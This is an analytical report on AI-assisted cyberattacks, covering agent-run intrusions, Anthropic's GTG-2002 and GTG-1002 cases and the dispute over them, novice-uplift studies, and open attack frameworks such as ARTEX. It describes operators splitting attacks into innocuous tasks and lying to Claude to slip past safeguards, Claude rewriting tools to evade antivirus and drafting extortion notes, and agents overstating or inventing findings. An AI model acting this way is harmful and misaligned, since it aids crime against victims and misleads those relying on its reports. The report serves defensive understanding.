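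Hutchins is right that signatures were weak before AI, and AI is weakening them further, even without a loop like GTG-20006's. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in that June in which the intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script to map the network. The script, which the security firm Huntress later recovered, was clumsy but unique, so no antivirus company could have had a signature for it. However, the intruder used it to collect lists of the network's users and computers. This is a familiar tactic, and behaviour-monitoring software has a fair chance of noticing it.

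Hutchins also tested AI models as malware writers and found that they favoured the most common techniques, which security products are best at detecting. This suggests that security products are likely to catch the malware of anyone who asks a model once and uses the result. The finding applies less to GTG-20006, whose agents could discard a version that was detected and try another. Hutchins gave the interview in April 2026, before Microsoft or Anthropic had described the operation.

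Agents can also try to change what malware does. According to Microsoft, the password stealer avoided one kind of action that triggers a behavioural alert. The same loop can therefore also work against behavioural detection, but this is much harder to evade because a password stealer, however it is written, has to read from one of the few places where a browser keeps its passwords. Microsoft listed alerts for many of the later steps, including the password theft and the malware's attempts to survive a restart. The list shows what Microsoft's products can detect, but not how often they detected it in time.

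The loop also depends on the attacker learning that a tool has been detected. This is easy when an antivirus product blocks the file in a test, but harder when an alert goes silently to an analyst at the victim's company, who may watch for a while before acting.

Anthropic's claim is therefore well supported for signatures but unproven for defence as a whole. Behavioural detection takes staff time, because somebody has to work out which alarms matter, and Microsoft warns that unrelated attackers may set off even its specific alert for this group. A defence ministry can pay people to do that around the clock. The dental wholesaler, with perhaps one person looking after its computers, is more likely to have only basic antivirus software. If rebuilding malware becomes cheap enough for ordinary criminals, businesses like that will have to pay for better protection or go without it.

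## AI agents that carry out an intrusion

The agents that rebuilt GTG-20006's malware did one job within a larger operation. Since mid-2025, attackers have also used agents to carry out most of an intrusion, from scanning the victim's systems to sorting the stolen files.

### How people and agents divide the work

A person chooses the target and starts the attack framework. A planning agent breaks the job into small tasks and hands them to other agents, which run hacking tools and report what they find. The planning agent uses their reports to choose the next tasks. At a few points the framework waits for the person to review the results and approve the next stage.

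An attacker using such a framework against the dental wholesaler might only have to type in the company's name. One agent would list the systems that staff can log in to from home, while another searched for leaked passwords. If the second agent found the warehouse manager's old password, the framework would send the attacker a short summary and a request for permission to use it. Some hours later, it would send a second summary listing data worth stealing, starting with the bank details of four thousand dental practices.

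The agents keep notes of the machines they have found, the passwords they have collected and what they have already tried. A language model does not retain information between sessions by itself, so without the notes the agent would have to start again each time. The notes also let a second person take over the operation.

With this set-up, one attacker can attack several victims at once without watching any of them closely. But the agents can build on each other's mistakes. If one wrongly reports that a password works, the others may waste hours on it unless a person or another part of the framework checks the password.

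### GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a cybercriminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort the victims. Claude Code can run the programs it writes. Anthropic calls the criminal GTG-2002 and the method "vibe hacking". Within a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

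Claude scanned thousands of remote-login systems to find vulnerable ones. Once inside a network, it looked for the most important servers and collected passwords. When Windows' antivirus software detected one of the criminal's tools, Claude wrote disguised versions of it. It then copied Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents from a defence contractor.

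The criminal threatened to publish victims' files rather than lock them. Claude read their stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited their finances and the regulations they might have broken. Most demands were for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, due within two or three days. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or extorting the individuals named in it.

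It is less clear how much of this the criminal decided. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic wrote in August that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, when Anthropic announced a more autonomous case, it wrote that humans in the earlier one had "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

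Both descriptions can be true, since a person can direct an operation in which a model carries out every step. But someone who read only one of them would get a very different idea of what happened from someone who read only the other.

### GTG-1002

The more autonomous case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002 (written GTG-10002 in Anthropic's September 2026 report). The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

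The group built a framework around Claude Code. It split each attack into tasks such as scanning for flaws, testing passwords and extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators also lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to spread through a network, and the choice of which data to take and keep. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

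The full report gives two examples. In one, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, broke in and explored the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, picked out the most powerful accounts, and copied and sorted the database's contents. Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

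The approvals gave people less control than it might seem. In the first example, Claude tested its attack code against the target before anyone approved the attack. In the second, it created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed them.

Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors may help explain why the operators broke into so few of the thirty targets, although Anthropic doesn't say so, and human spies often fail too.

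Even a few successful intrusions were valuable to the group, because the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases for proprietary information and ranked it by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic found signs that the operators then passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### The dispute over the November 2025 report

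Within days, many security researchers said publicly that Anthropic had oversold the case. Their complaint about missing technical evidence was the easiest to verify. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files, which threat-intelligence reports normally list so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have targeted them.

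*Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an article in The Stack, quotes critics of Anthropic's report. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive-security specialist known as djnn complained that it did not name the tools, say what the group had stolen, or explain how a defender would recognise an AI agent on a network. The Stack contrasted it with a report from the security firm Volexity a month earlier. Volexity had also concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using language models, partly because the group made nonsensical decisions, but it published indicators.

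Klein replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, and did not want to give them to the general public. Private sharing may well have protected the companies that received the indicators, but the critics were right that outside researchers had no way to check Anthropic's story. Anthropic seems to have changed its practice. In September 2026 it published indicators for several of its new cases, including server addresses and domain names.

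Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Daniel Card, another security professional, pointed out that most organisations still can't get their staff to choose decent passwords, and that attackers were already doing these organisations serious damage with simple scripts.

Anthropic's report had already described the tools as standard network scanners, password crackers and other open-source programs, connected to Claude by custom software. Beaumont took the use of familiar tools to mean that defenders already had ways to catch the attack, while Anthropic thought it meant that other groups could copy the attack without rare skills or secret software.

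Both inferences were reasonable, and events have supported Anthropic's. By September 2026 the company had seen criminals, hacktivists and spies use the same method, some of them with a free framework they had downloaded instead of building their own. It also reported that none of these operations had depended on an entirely new technique, so Beaumont's point about defence still applies.

The argument about autonomy was harder to resolve because Anthropic never defined what its 80–90% figure measured. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened, or how reliable the results were. SC Media saw a tension between the figure and Anthropic's admission that the model's findings were often wrong.

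Anthropic says it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Other measures would give different results. In Anthropic's two worked examples, people accounted for only around 4% of the time, if the shorter human times are paired with the shorter AI times and the longer with the longer, but they made nearly all the critical decisions. These measures all leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and the most "human intensive".

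Anthropic also corrected its claim about the AI's speed. Its post originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but the next day Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A person is still very unlikely to have typed each request at that rate, but the rate reveals little about how well the model chose its next step.

Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This is more useful than any percentage because it is an estimate of uplift, but he did not explain how Anthropic arrived at it. He conceded that the operation was not fully automatic, and CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a person had to check Claude's output or send it back to work.

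The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That description is better than the one in Anthropic's earlier public post, which misleadingly said the attack was executed "without substantial human intervention". Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared before two of the committee's subcommittees in December 2025.

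Some critics doubted that the model could have done the work. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of models than other people could. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that other researchers had found that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, and that automated attacks were little better than hacking tools that had existed for decades.

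These doubts were fair in November 2025, when the main evidence came from Anthropic, which sold the model. But Anthropic had described a model that made frequent mistakes inside a framework that skilled people had built to manage it. That setup is quite different from what most of the doubters would have tried themselves.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate its competitors, and so did Meta, which released open models, but neither company's interest is evidence of what the hackers did.

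### Was it China?

Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared not to work on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence he could not disclose. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

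The office hours are weak evidence, since many people in the region work the same hours and a careful group could fake them. The overlap with known hackers would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details, so outsiders have to take its attribution largely on trust.

A hacker and commentator known as the Grugq asked why Chinese attackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found the choice odd, because an American provider was likely to notice the attackers. She suggested they wanted Washington to see what they could do.

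A simpler explanation is that the Chinese group used the best tool it could get and accepted the risk of losing some accounts. OpenAI had been banning accounts linked to Chinese state hackers since February 2024, so it was not unusual for a Chinese group to use an American model. Some groups now take more care. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group ran open-weight models on cloud systems it had broken into, where no provider could read its requests.

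### An intrusion in under ten hours

Two cases from September 2026 answer some of the doubts about GTG-1002, because the evidence came from investigators who worked on the victims' side.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a break-in at a large company. The attacker got in through a software interface the company had left open to the internet, and an AI agent mapped the internal systems. Other agents searched the company's source code for passwords and access tokens. The attacker used these to reach the system where the company kept its most sensitive credentials, and from there took control of administrator accounts. The agents then misused the company's software-building system to obtain the keys to its cloud services.

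The operation took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that a comparable job would normally take several coordinated teams of professional testers about two weeks, but this is not a measured time for people working on the same network. On that estimate, the agents were more than thirty times as fast in calendar time. Two working weeks contain about eighty hours, so the agents were about eight times as fast in working time, and they also replaced several teams.

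The attacker used more than fifty techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known hacking methods, and did not need a previously unknown flaw. The agents gave the attacker many ways to get back in, and could set up and test these in parallel. The agents also ran some of their work on the victim's own AI service, so the victim paid for part of the attack.

In one failed attempt, the attacker tried to plant back doors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. An ordinary rule against unapproved changes to important code blocked the changes, and the agents' ability to try things quickly did not help them get around it.

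During ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used several leading AI models and frameworks designed for attacks. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found requests to several models running in parallel, structured notes that agents had passed between sessions, and scripts that it was highly confident AI had written. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page audit of the company's security, which listed dozens of the weaknesses exploited in the attack.

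Unit 42 first called the case a ransomware attack. According to Fidelis Security, Unit 42 later clarified that the case was an intrusion followed by ransom negotiations. Unit 42's diagram shows a person setting the objectives and making the consequential decisions. Its opening sentence, which says the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", therefore overstates how independent the attack was.

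### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Six days later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a mass theft of login credentials that investigators at Google's Mandiant had traced. A criminal, apparently after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others. The criminal built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents scanned for targets and collected thousands of other organisations' and users' credentials, all in less than six hours.

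SiliconANGLE reports that the agents fixed technical problems and switched internet addresses without help from an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate.

Building the framework had been the hardest part for GTG-1002. According to ITPro, this criminal planned, built and ran the campaign within the six hours. The comparison makes the newer attack look somewhat more impressive than it was, because the criminal had prepared some of the instructions in advance and had already broken into the first organisation. Collecting credentials in bulk is also simpler than finding secrets inside a government agency. Even so, a task that took a state-sponsored group considerable engineering in 2025 had become much easier a year later.

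The number of stolen credentials is a better measure of the campaign's scale than of the harm it did. Some of the credentials may have been out of date or protected by a second login check, and thieves often sell credentials instead of using them. Google's Hultquist was most worried about speed, and expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

Google said in the same report that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. It had seen a suspected Chinese group use Gemini to design one, but the group never got it working. Google's statement is now partly out of date. It later discovered an exposed server with a framework that found and exploited flaws without human involvement, although people had set up the framework and connected it to its models.

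The Unit 42 and Google cases show that agents can carry out long parts of a real intrusion, which many critics doubted in 2025. The cases do not confirm Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% or its attribution of GTG-1002 to China. No outside investigator has published evidence on either.

Attackers have also begun to check for false claims by their AI agents. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report, had a framework that tested whether each reported way in worked before adding it to the results. A hacktivist, GTG-50029, had agents vet findings from different AI models. Such checks suit hacking well because whether a password opens an account can be tested directly. They help less in judging whether a stolen document is important, so a person may still have to read it.

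### Levels of autonomy

eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google describes a progression from simple prompting to AI-assisted automation and then to agent-run operations. Anthropic describes a similar range and places its own cases along it.

| What the AI did | What people did | Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to write malware, phishing kits and surveillance tools in conversation | Used the results themselves | Various actors |
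| Ran commands on victims' networks, collected passwords and copied data | Made each targeting decision | GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group |
| Attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days | Gave minimal input or supervision | GTG-50014, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates; GTG-50020; GTG-50029 |
| Ran at set times without supervision | Set up the schedule | GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates; GTG-20006 |

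GTG-20006 appears twice because the levels describe tasks better than groups. People directed its break-ins, while scheduled jobs renewed its stolen access tokens and emptied victims' cloud storage. GTG-10007 had thirteen agents collecting documents around the clock, but its members took part directly in the intrusions.

More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. GTG-10007's thirteen agents needed no supervision, but they downloaded material that anyone could read, such as American military contract notices. Anthropic says that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

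In one suspected ShinyHunters break-in, AI agents did nearly all the work. They used a breach at a software company to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and in about 34 hours they collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations. In another, Claude helped the attacker understand a software company's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, and the attacker took data from thousands of the company's customers. The scale of each theft depended more on how many customers' records the company held and how much of its system the attacker could reach than on how independently the AI worked.

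Anthropic finds that human attackers still make the decisions that matter most to them: whom to attack, how to make money from the results, and whether the results are any good. They may have reasons other than AI's limits, since GTG-2002 had Claude work out ransom demands in August 2025. A criminal may want to make the final decision on a half-million-dollar demand, and a spy agency has diplomatic reasons to care which ministry its hackers break into.

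Having a person make those decisions does little to limit the number of attacks. If each GTG-1002 campaign needed six twenty-minute decisions, an operator would spend two hours on it. Checking the model's output for false claims would take more time, but one operator working from nine to six could still supervise several campaigns a day.

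## What AI lets small and unskilled attackers do

An operator who supervises several campaigns a day saves labour but still has to know how to run a campaign. Some of the people in the threat-intelligence reports apparently didn't know how, and it is less clear how much AI can help them.

### Skill and labour

Skill uplift lets attackers do something they couldn't do before, while labour uplift lets them do alone what used to take a team. It is skill uplift when a driver sacked by the dental wholesaler, who has never written code, gets an AI agent to lock the ordering system. It is labour uplift when an experienced thief uses the same agent to rob forty wholesalers in a month instead of one. Of Anthropic's three measures, speed and scale mostly reflect labour uplift, and depth mostly reflects skill uplift.

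Labour uplift is easier to find in the record than skill uplift. Investigators can count the victims, the hours and the people involved, and compare them with similar attacks from before AI. To show skill uplift, they need evidence of what the attacker could not do without AI. Failed attempts from before the attacker had a model would be good evidence, as would a chat log in which someone asks about the basics and then produces something advanced. Heavy use of AI alone does not show skill uplift, because many good programmers now let a model write code they could have written themselves.

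The effect of AI should be judged against what the same attacker could have done without it, using other available help. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, describes a long-established trade in ready-made scripts and rented services, which leaves many criminals with little need for technical skill. AI gives an unskilled attacker skill uplift only if it lets them do more than they could have done with those scripts and services.

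### Trials with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for Britain's AI Security Institute in which 157 volunteers, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted hacking exercises. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Three of the exercises required a complete attack.

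AI made little difference in the trial. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. Splitting the participants by skill and access to AI left small groups, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and encouraged them to continue.

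In 2026 some of the same researchers gave the trial's exercises to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers ran the agent themselves, but their instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do the same.

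That is strong evidence that the 2025 trial understates what a novice can do today. It is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because the designers of such exercises build in a way to break in, and nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

In a contest run by Hack The Box, a security-training company, however, AI agents raised the output of elite teams by up to 4.1 times, with weaker results for less-skilled teams, according to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026). The agents weren't assigned at random, so the elite teams that used them may already have been better. Still, beginners would plausibly gain most on easy tasks they couldn't otherwise start, and experts on hard tasks, where someone has to notice that the agent has gone wrong.

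### A hacktivist with 42 targets

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist apparently worked alone and used stolen access to the model. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14.

In one session, the hacktivist used Claude to write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attack compromised at least four sites. Elsewhere, the hacktivist's agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The other stolen data included party donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors.

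The hacktivist then built a search service on the dark web that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health identifiers and data from justice systems. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

AI clearly saved the attacker labour here. To build the search service, the attacker had to clean and match records from many sources, rank the results and test the software, all while running a hacking campaign. Much of the harm came from this ordinary software engineering. Other thieves had already taken a lot of the data, but it was disorganised, which gave the people in it some protection. One person with AI could organise the data and remove that protection.

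The evidence of skill uplift is weaker. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't describe what this one could do before using AI. The WordPress attack is the best hint of uplift, since few beginners could have written it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the flaw.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

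GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each with their own tools. One of them, another French speaker, used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for login secrets that developers had left in the code. Software checked the secrets and sorted the working ones into more than 100 categories. This system and a similar one for stealing developers' access tokens supplied the logins for most of the operator's confirmed breaches.

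Another affiliate specialised in supply-chain attacks, breaking into one supplier to reach its customers. It stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. In a different breach, the attackers used one developer's stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay.

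Three hours is fast, but Anthropic doesn't say how long a skilled person with the same token would have needed. If the token gave access to enough systems, that person might have needed only an afternoon. The 1.8 million apps are better evidence because no criminal group could have read them all by hand, although ordinary software could have done much of the searching without a language model.

Anthropic also found that the operators often didn't understand the systems they were in. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left the details to it. This is a modest skill uplift, and it could help even an experienced thief, who may know one company's cloud set-up well but not understand another's.

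### Ransomware from a seller who needed AI to write it

The clearest case of an attacker without the necessary skill is an older one, GTG-5004, a ransomware seller based in Britain whom Anthropic described in August 2025. The seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January of that year. The basic ransomware cost $400, a full kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

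Anthropic, which could see the seller's exchanges with Claude, concluded that the seller could not have written or debugged the encryption or evasion features without help. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who also relied heavily on Claude but already knew a great deal about how Windows works. Code that Claude wrote for this developer appeared on VirusTotal within two hours. Of the two, only the seller seems to have gained an ability that was previously out of reach.

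It is less clear that the seller's customers gained anything, because criminals could already buy or rent ransomware from people who knew how to write it. Anthropic doesn't report how many copies the seller sold or name any victims. Hughes and colleagues found only fairly trivial products advertised on the forums as AI-coded, though sellers have little reason to admit that they couldn't have written a product themselves.

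North Korea's fake IT workers may be better evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skill. Anthropic found that some of them seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet employers kept paying them. North Korea used to train such workers for years at leading universities, which probably limited how many it could place abroad. If AI can replace much of that training, North Korea can expand the scheme.

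### The FortiGate campaign

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where a low-skilled attacker gets stuck. Investigators at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium.

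The operator got in by trying commonly reused passwords on management pages that organisations had left open to the internet without a second login check. Password-guessing software is much older than language models, so AI may have added little at this stage. It probably helped more afterwards. Each firewall's settings contained passwords and a description of the network behind it, which the operator decoded and sorted with AI-written programs. The operator then used at least two commercial models to help plan the next moves.

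In several organisations, the operator then took the complete database of network logins. The operator also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before locking a victim's files, but AWS does not report that any ransomware attack followed.

The figure of 600 counts devices rather than organisations, and AWS saw clusters of firewalls that seemed to belong to one large organisation or to a company managing networks for others. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* gives a much larger number, 2,516 targets in 106 countries, from logs on the operator's server. The operator's software processed those targets but did not necessarily enter their networks. However, each run began with a firewall's settings, and CyberInsider describes thousands of stolen sets, so the operator may have held the settings of more than 600 firewalls.

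The operator largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. Attempts to use publicly known software flaws failed because victims had installed the fixes, closed the relevant connections or were running versions without the flaw. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the operator could not repair a failed attack or think of another. In notes on one victim, the operator admitted that its main systems were "well-protected". The operator moved on to easier targets when faced with defences like these.

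AWS thinks that a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. The need for a larger team is more convincing than the need for a more skilled one, because guessing a reused password takes little skill. The operator's failures are also a reason not to read too much into the agent's success in the hacking exercises. The operator had help from Claude and DeepSeek, according to CyberInsider, but was attacking real networks, some of which may have had no easy way in, even for an expert.

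### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic said in its September 2026 report that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Journalists emphasized different points in their coverage. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) led with the point that state hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covered the hacking cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

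Anthropic mostly treats an operation as sophisticated if it hits many victims at once with purpose-built tools, and its cases are persuasive evidence that one person can now run such an operation. But it also says that the attacks used familiar methods, such as stealing passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched devices, and that AI left the potential payoffs largely unchanged. The number of victims therefore doesn't show that the individual break-ins were difficult.

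The claim also depends on the attackers being unsophisticated, and most of those whose break-ins Anthropic describes had some relevant background.

| Group | Background that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Links to an established Russian espionage group |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected links to a collective with a history of large data thefts |
| GTG-50020 | Earlier break-ins at hotel-booking and financial technology platforms |
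| GTG-10007 | Two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company |
| GTG-50029 | None |

A collective's history is weak evidence of any one affiliate's skill, and someone who has done an internship is not necessarily an expert. The students' group targeted roughly fifty organisations and broke into several, so AI may well have taken them further than they could have gone without it. But the attackers who most plainly lacked skill, the ransomware seller and the FortiGate operator, had the least impressive attacks. Anthropic names no victims of the seller's product, and the operator struggled whenever a victim had kept its software up to date.

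AI also doesn't seem to have made these attackers more careful. The affiliate who searched the Android apps exposed the address of one of their own servers and several access tokens. The FortiGate operator kept attack plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which is how AWS learned so much. Such mistakes are probably more common in published cases than among attackers generally, since careful attackers are harder to catch.

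Anthropic's claim is therefore right about how much work a small attacker can do, but the published cases do not yet show beginners defeating good defences. The hacking exercises give some reason to expect that to change, because agents now handle steps that neither the novices nor the technical participants could complete in 2025.

### New attackers or existing ones?

Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether AI is bringing new people into hacking. They collected 97,895 forum threads related to AI from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later extended the study to July 2026.

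Researchers found that low-skilled forum members got little from AI coding tools and still preferred ready-made scripts. Members who could already program used chatbots to save time, much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets before. Several members argued that a beginner wouldn't know which part of a program had broken, or even how to ask the model to fix it. From January 2026, forum members began using Claude in large numbers, mostly for general programming. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI tools, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it.

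The researchers argue that if AI were turning beginners into capable hackers, the forums would be full of examples, because members gain status by showing off methods that work and sellers would advertise with such successes. This is a good argument, and it fits the backgrounds of most attackers in Anthropic's report. So far, AI seems mainly to have given existing attackers more capacity.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups and people who work alone. This gap is serious because a beginner with a capable agent has less need to ask strangers for help. Hughes and colleagues reply, in effect, that newcomers value companionship as much as knowledge. That may be true of people who want to be hackers, but a driver with a grudge against the wholesaler that sacked them may only want to hurt the business.

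Safeguards in AI models are likely to hinder newcomers more than experienced attackers, because a beginner may have to give up when a model refuses a step that an experienced attacker could do by hand. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Forum members complained that methods for getting round safeguards had become hard to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within days.

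Experienced thieves with time to spare are probably the more immediate danger to the dental wholesaler. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make it worth robbing organisations that weren't previously worth the effort. The wholesaler is a likely target because it has eighty staff, one reused password and the bank details of four thousand dental practices.

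## Free attack frameworks and stolen access to models

An experienced thief who wants to rob more wholesalers needs an AI model and software to direct it. An AI company can close the thief's account, but this does less to stop the thief if they can download the software for free and connect it to a stolen account or to an open-weight model that no company monitors.

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework in 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic had found both GTG-50020 and the hacktivist GTG-50029 using PentAGI, a free framework that does much of the same work.

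PentAGI is a penetration-testing tool. Penetration testers break into a company's systems with its permission and report the weak points so that the company can fix them. Criminals take nearly the same steps, and a program cannot reliably detect whether its user has permission. The dental wholesaler could never afford a team of testers but might be able to use a free tool, which is a good reason to publish one.

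Attackers soon began using these tools. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) links to its own reports of attackers misusing a framework called HexStrike in September 2025 and deploying another, CyberStrikeAI, in March 2026. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, names five frameworks: HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI, Cairn and ARTEX. ARTEX is the newest and seems to have spread the furthest.

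### ARTEX

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The Wall Street Journal later identified the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). An ARTEX user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents divides up the work, much as GTG-1002's agents did. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user has to connect one.

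The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates malicious use of the framework to August at the latest. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The security firm CrowdStrike described attacks on that sector in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October.

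The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub the next day. In a statement, the developer said ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and promised not to release any more public versions.

An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, users had copied it more than 6,900 times, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). On 20 November, they were making a new copy about every two minutes. The FBI also knows of a commercial version, ARTEX PRO.

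Researchers can track the spread because each user runs a control page, or console, on a server, and every version of the console displays the same small icon. The Hacker News reports that 8,427 consoles were exposed to the internet between 1 June and 24 November, a count it links to the security firm Intezer. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

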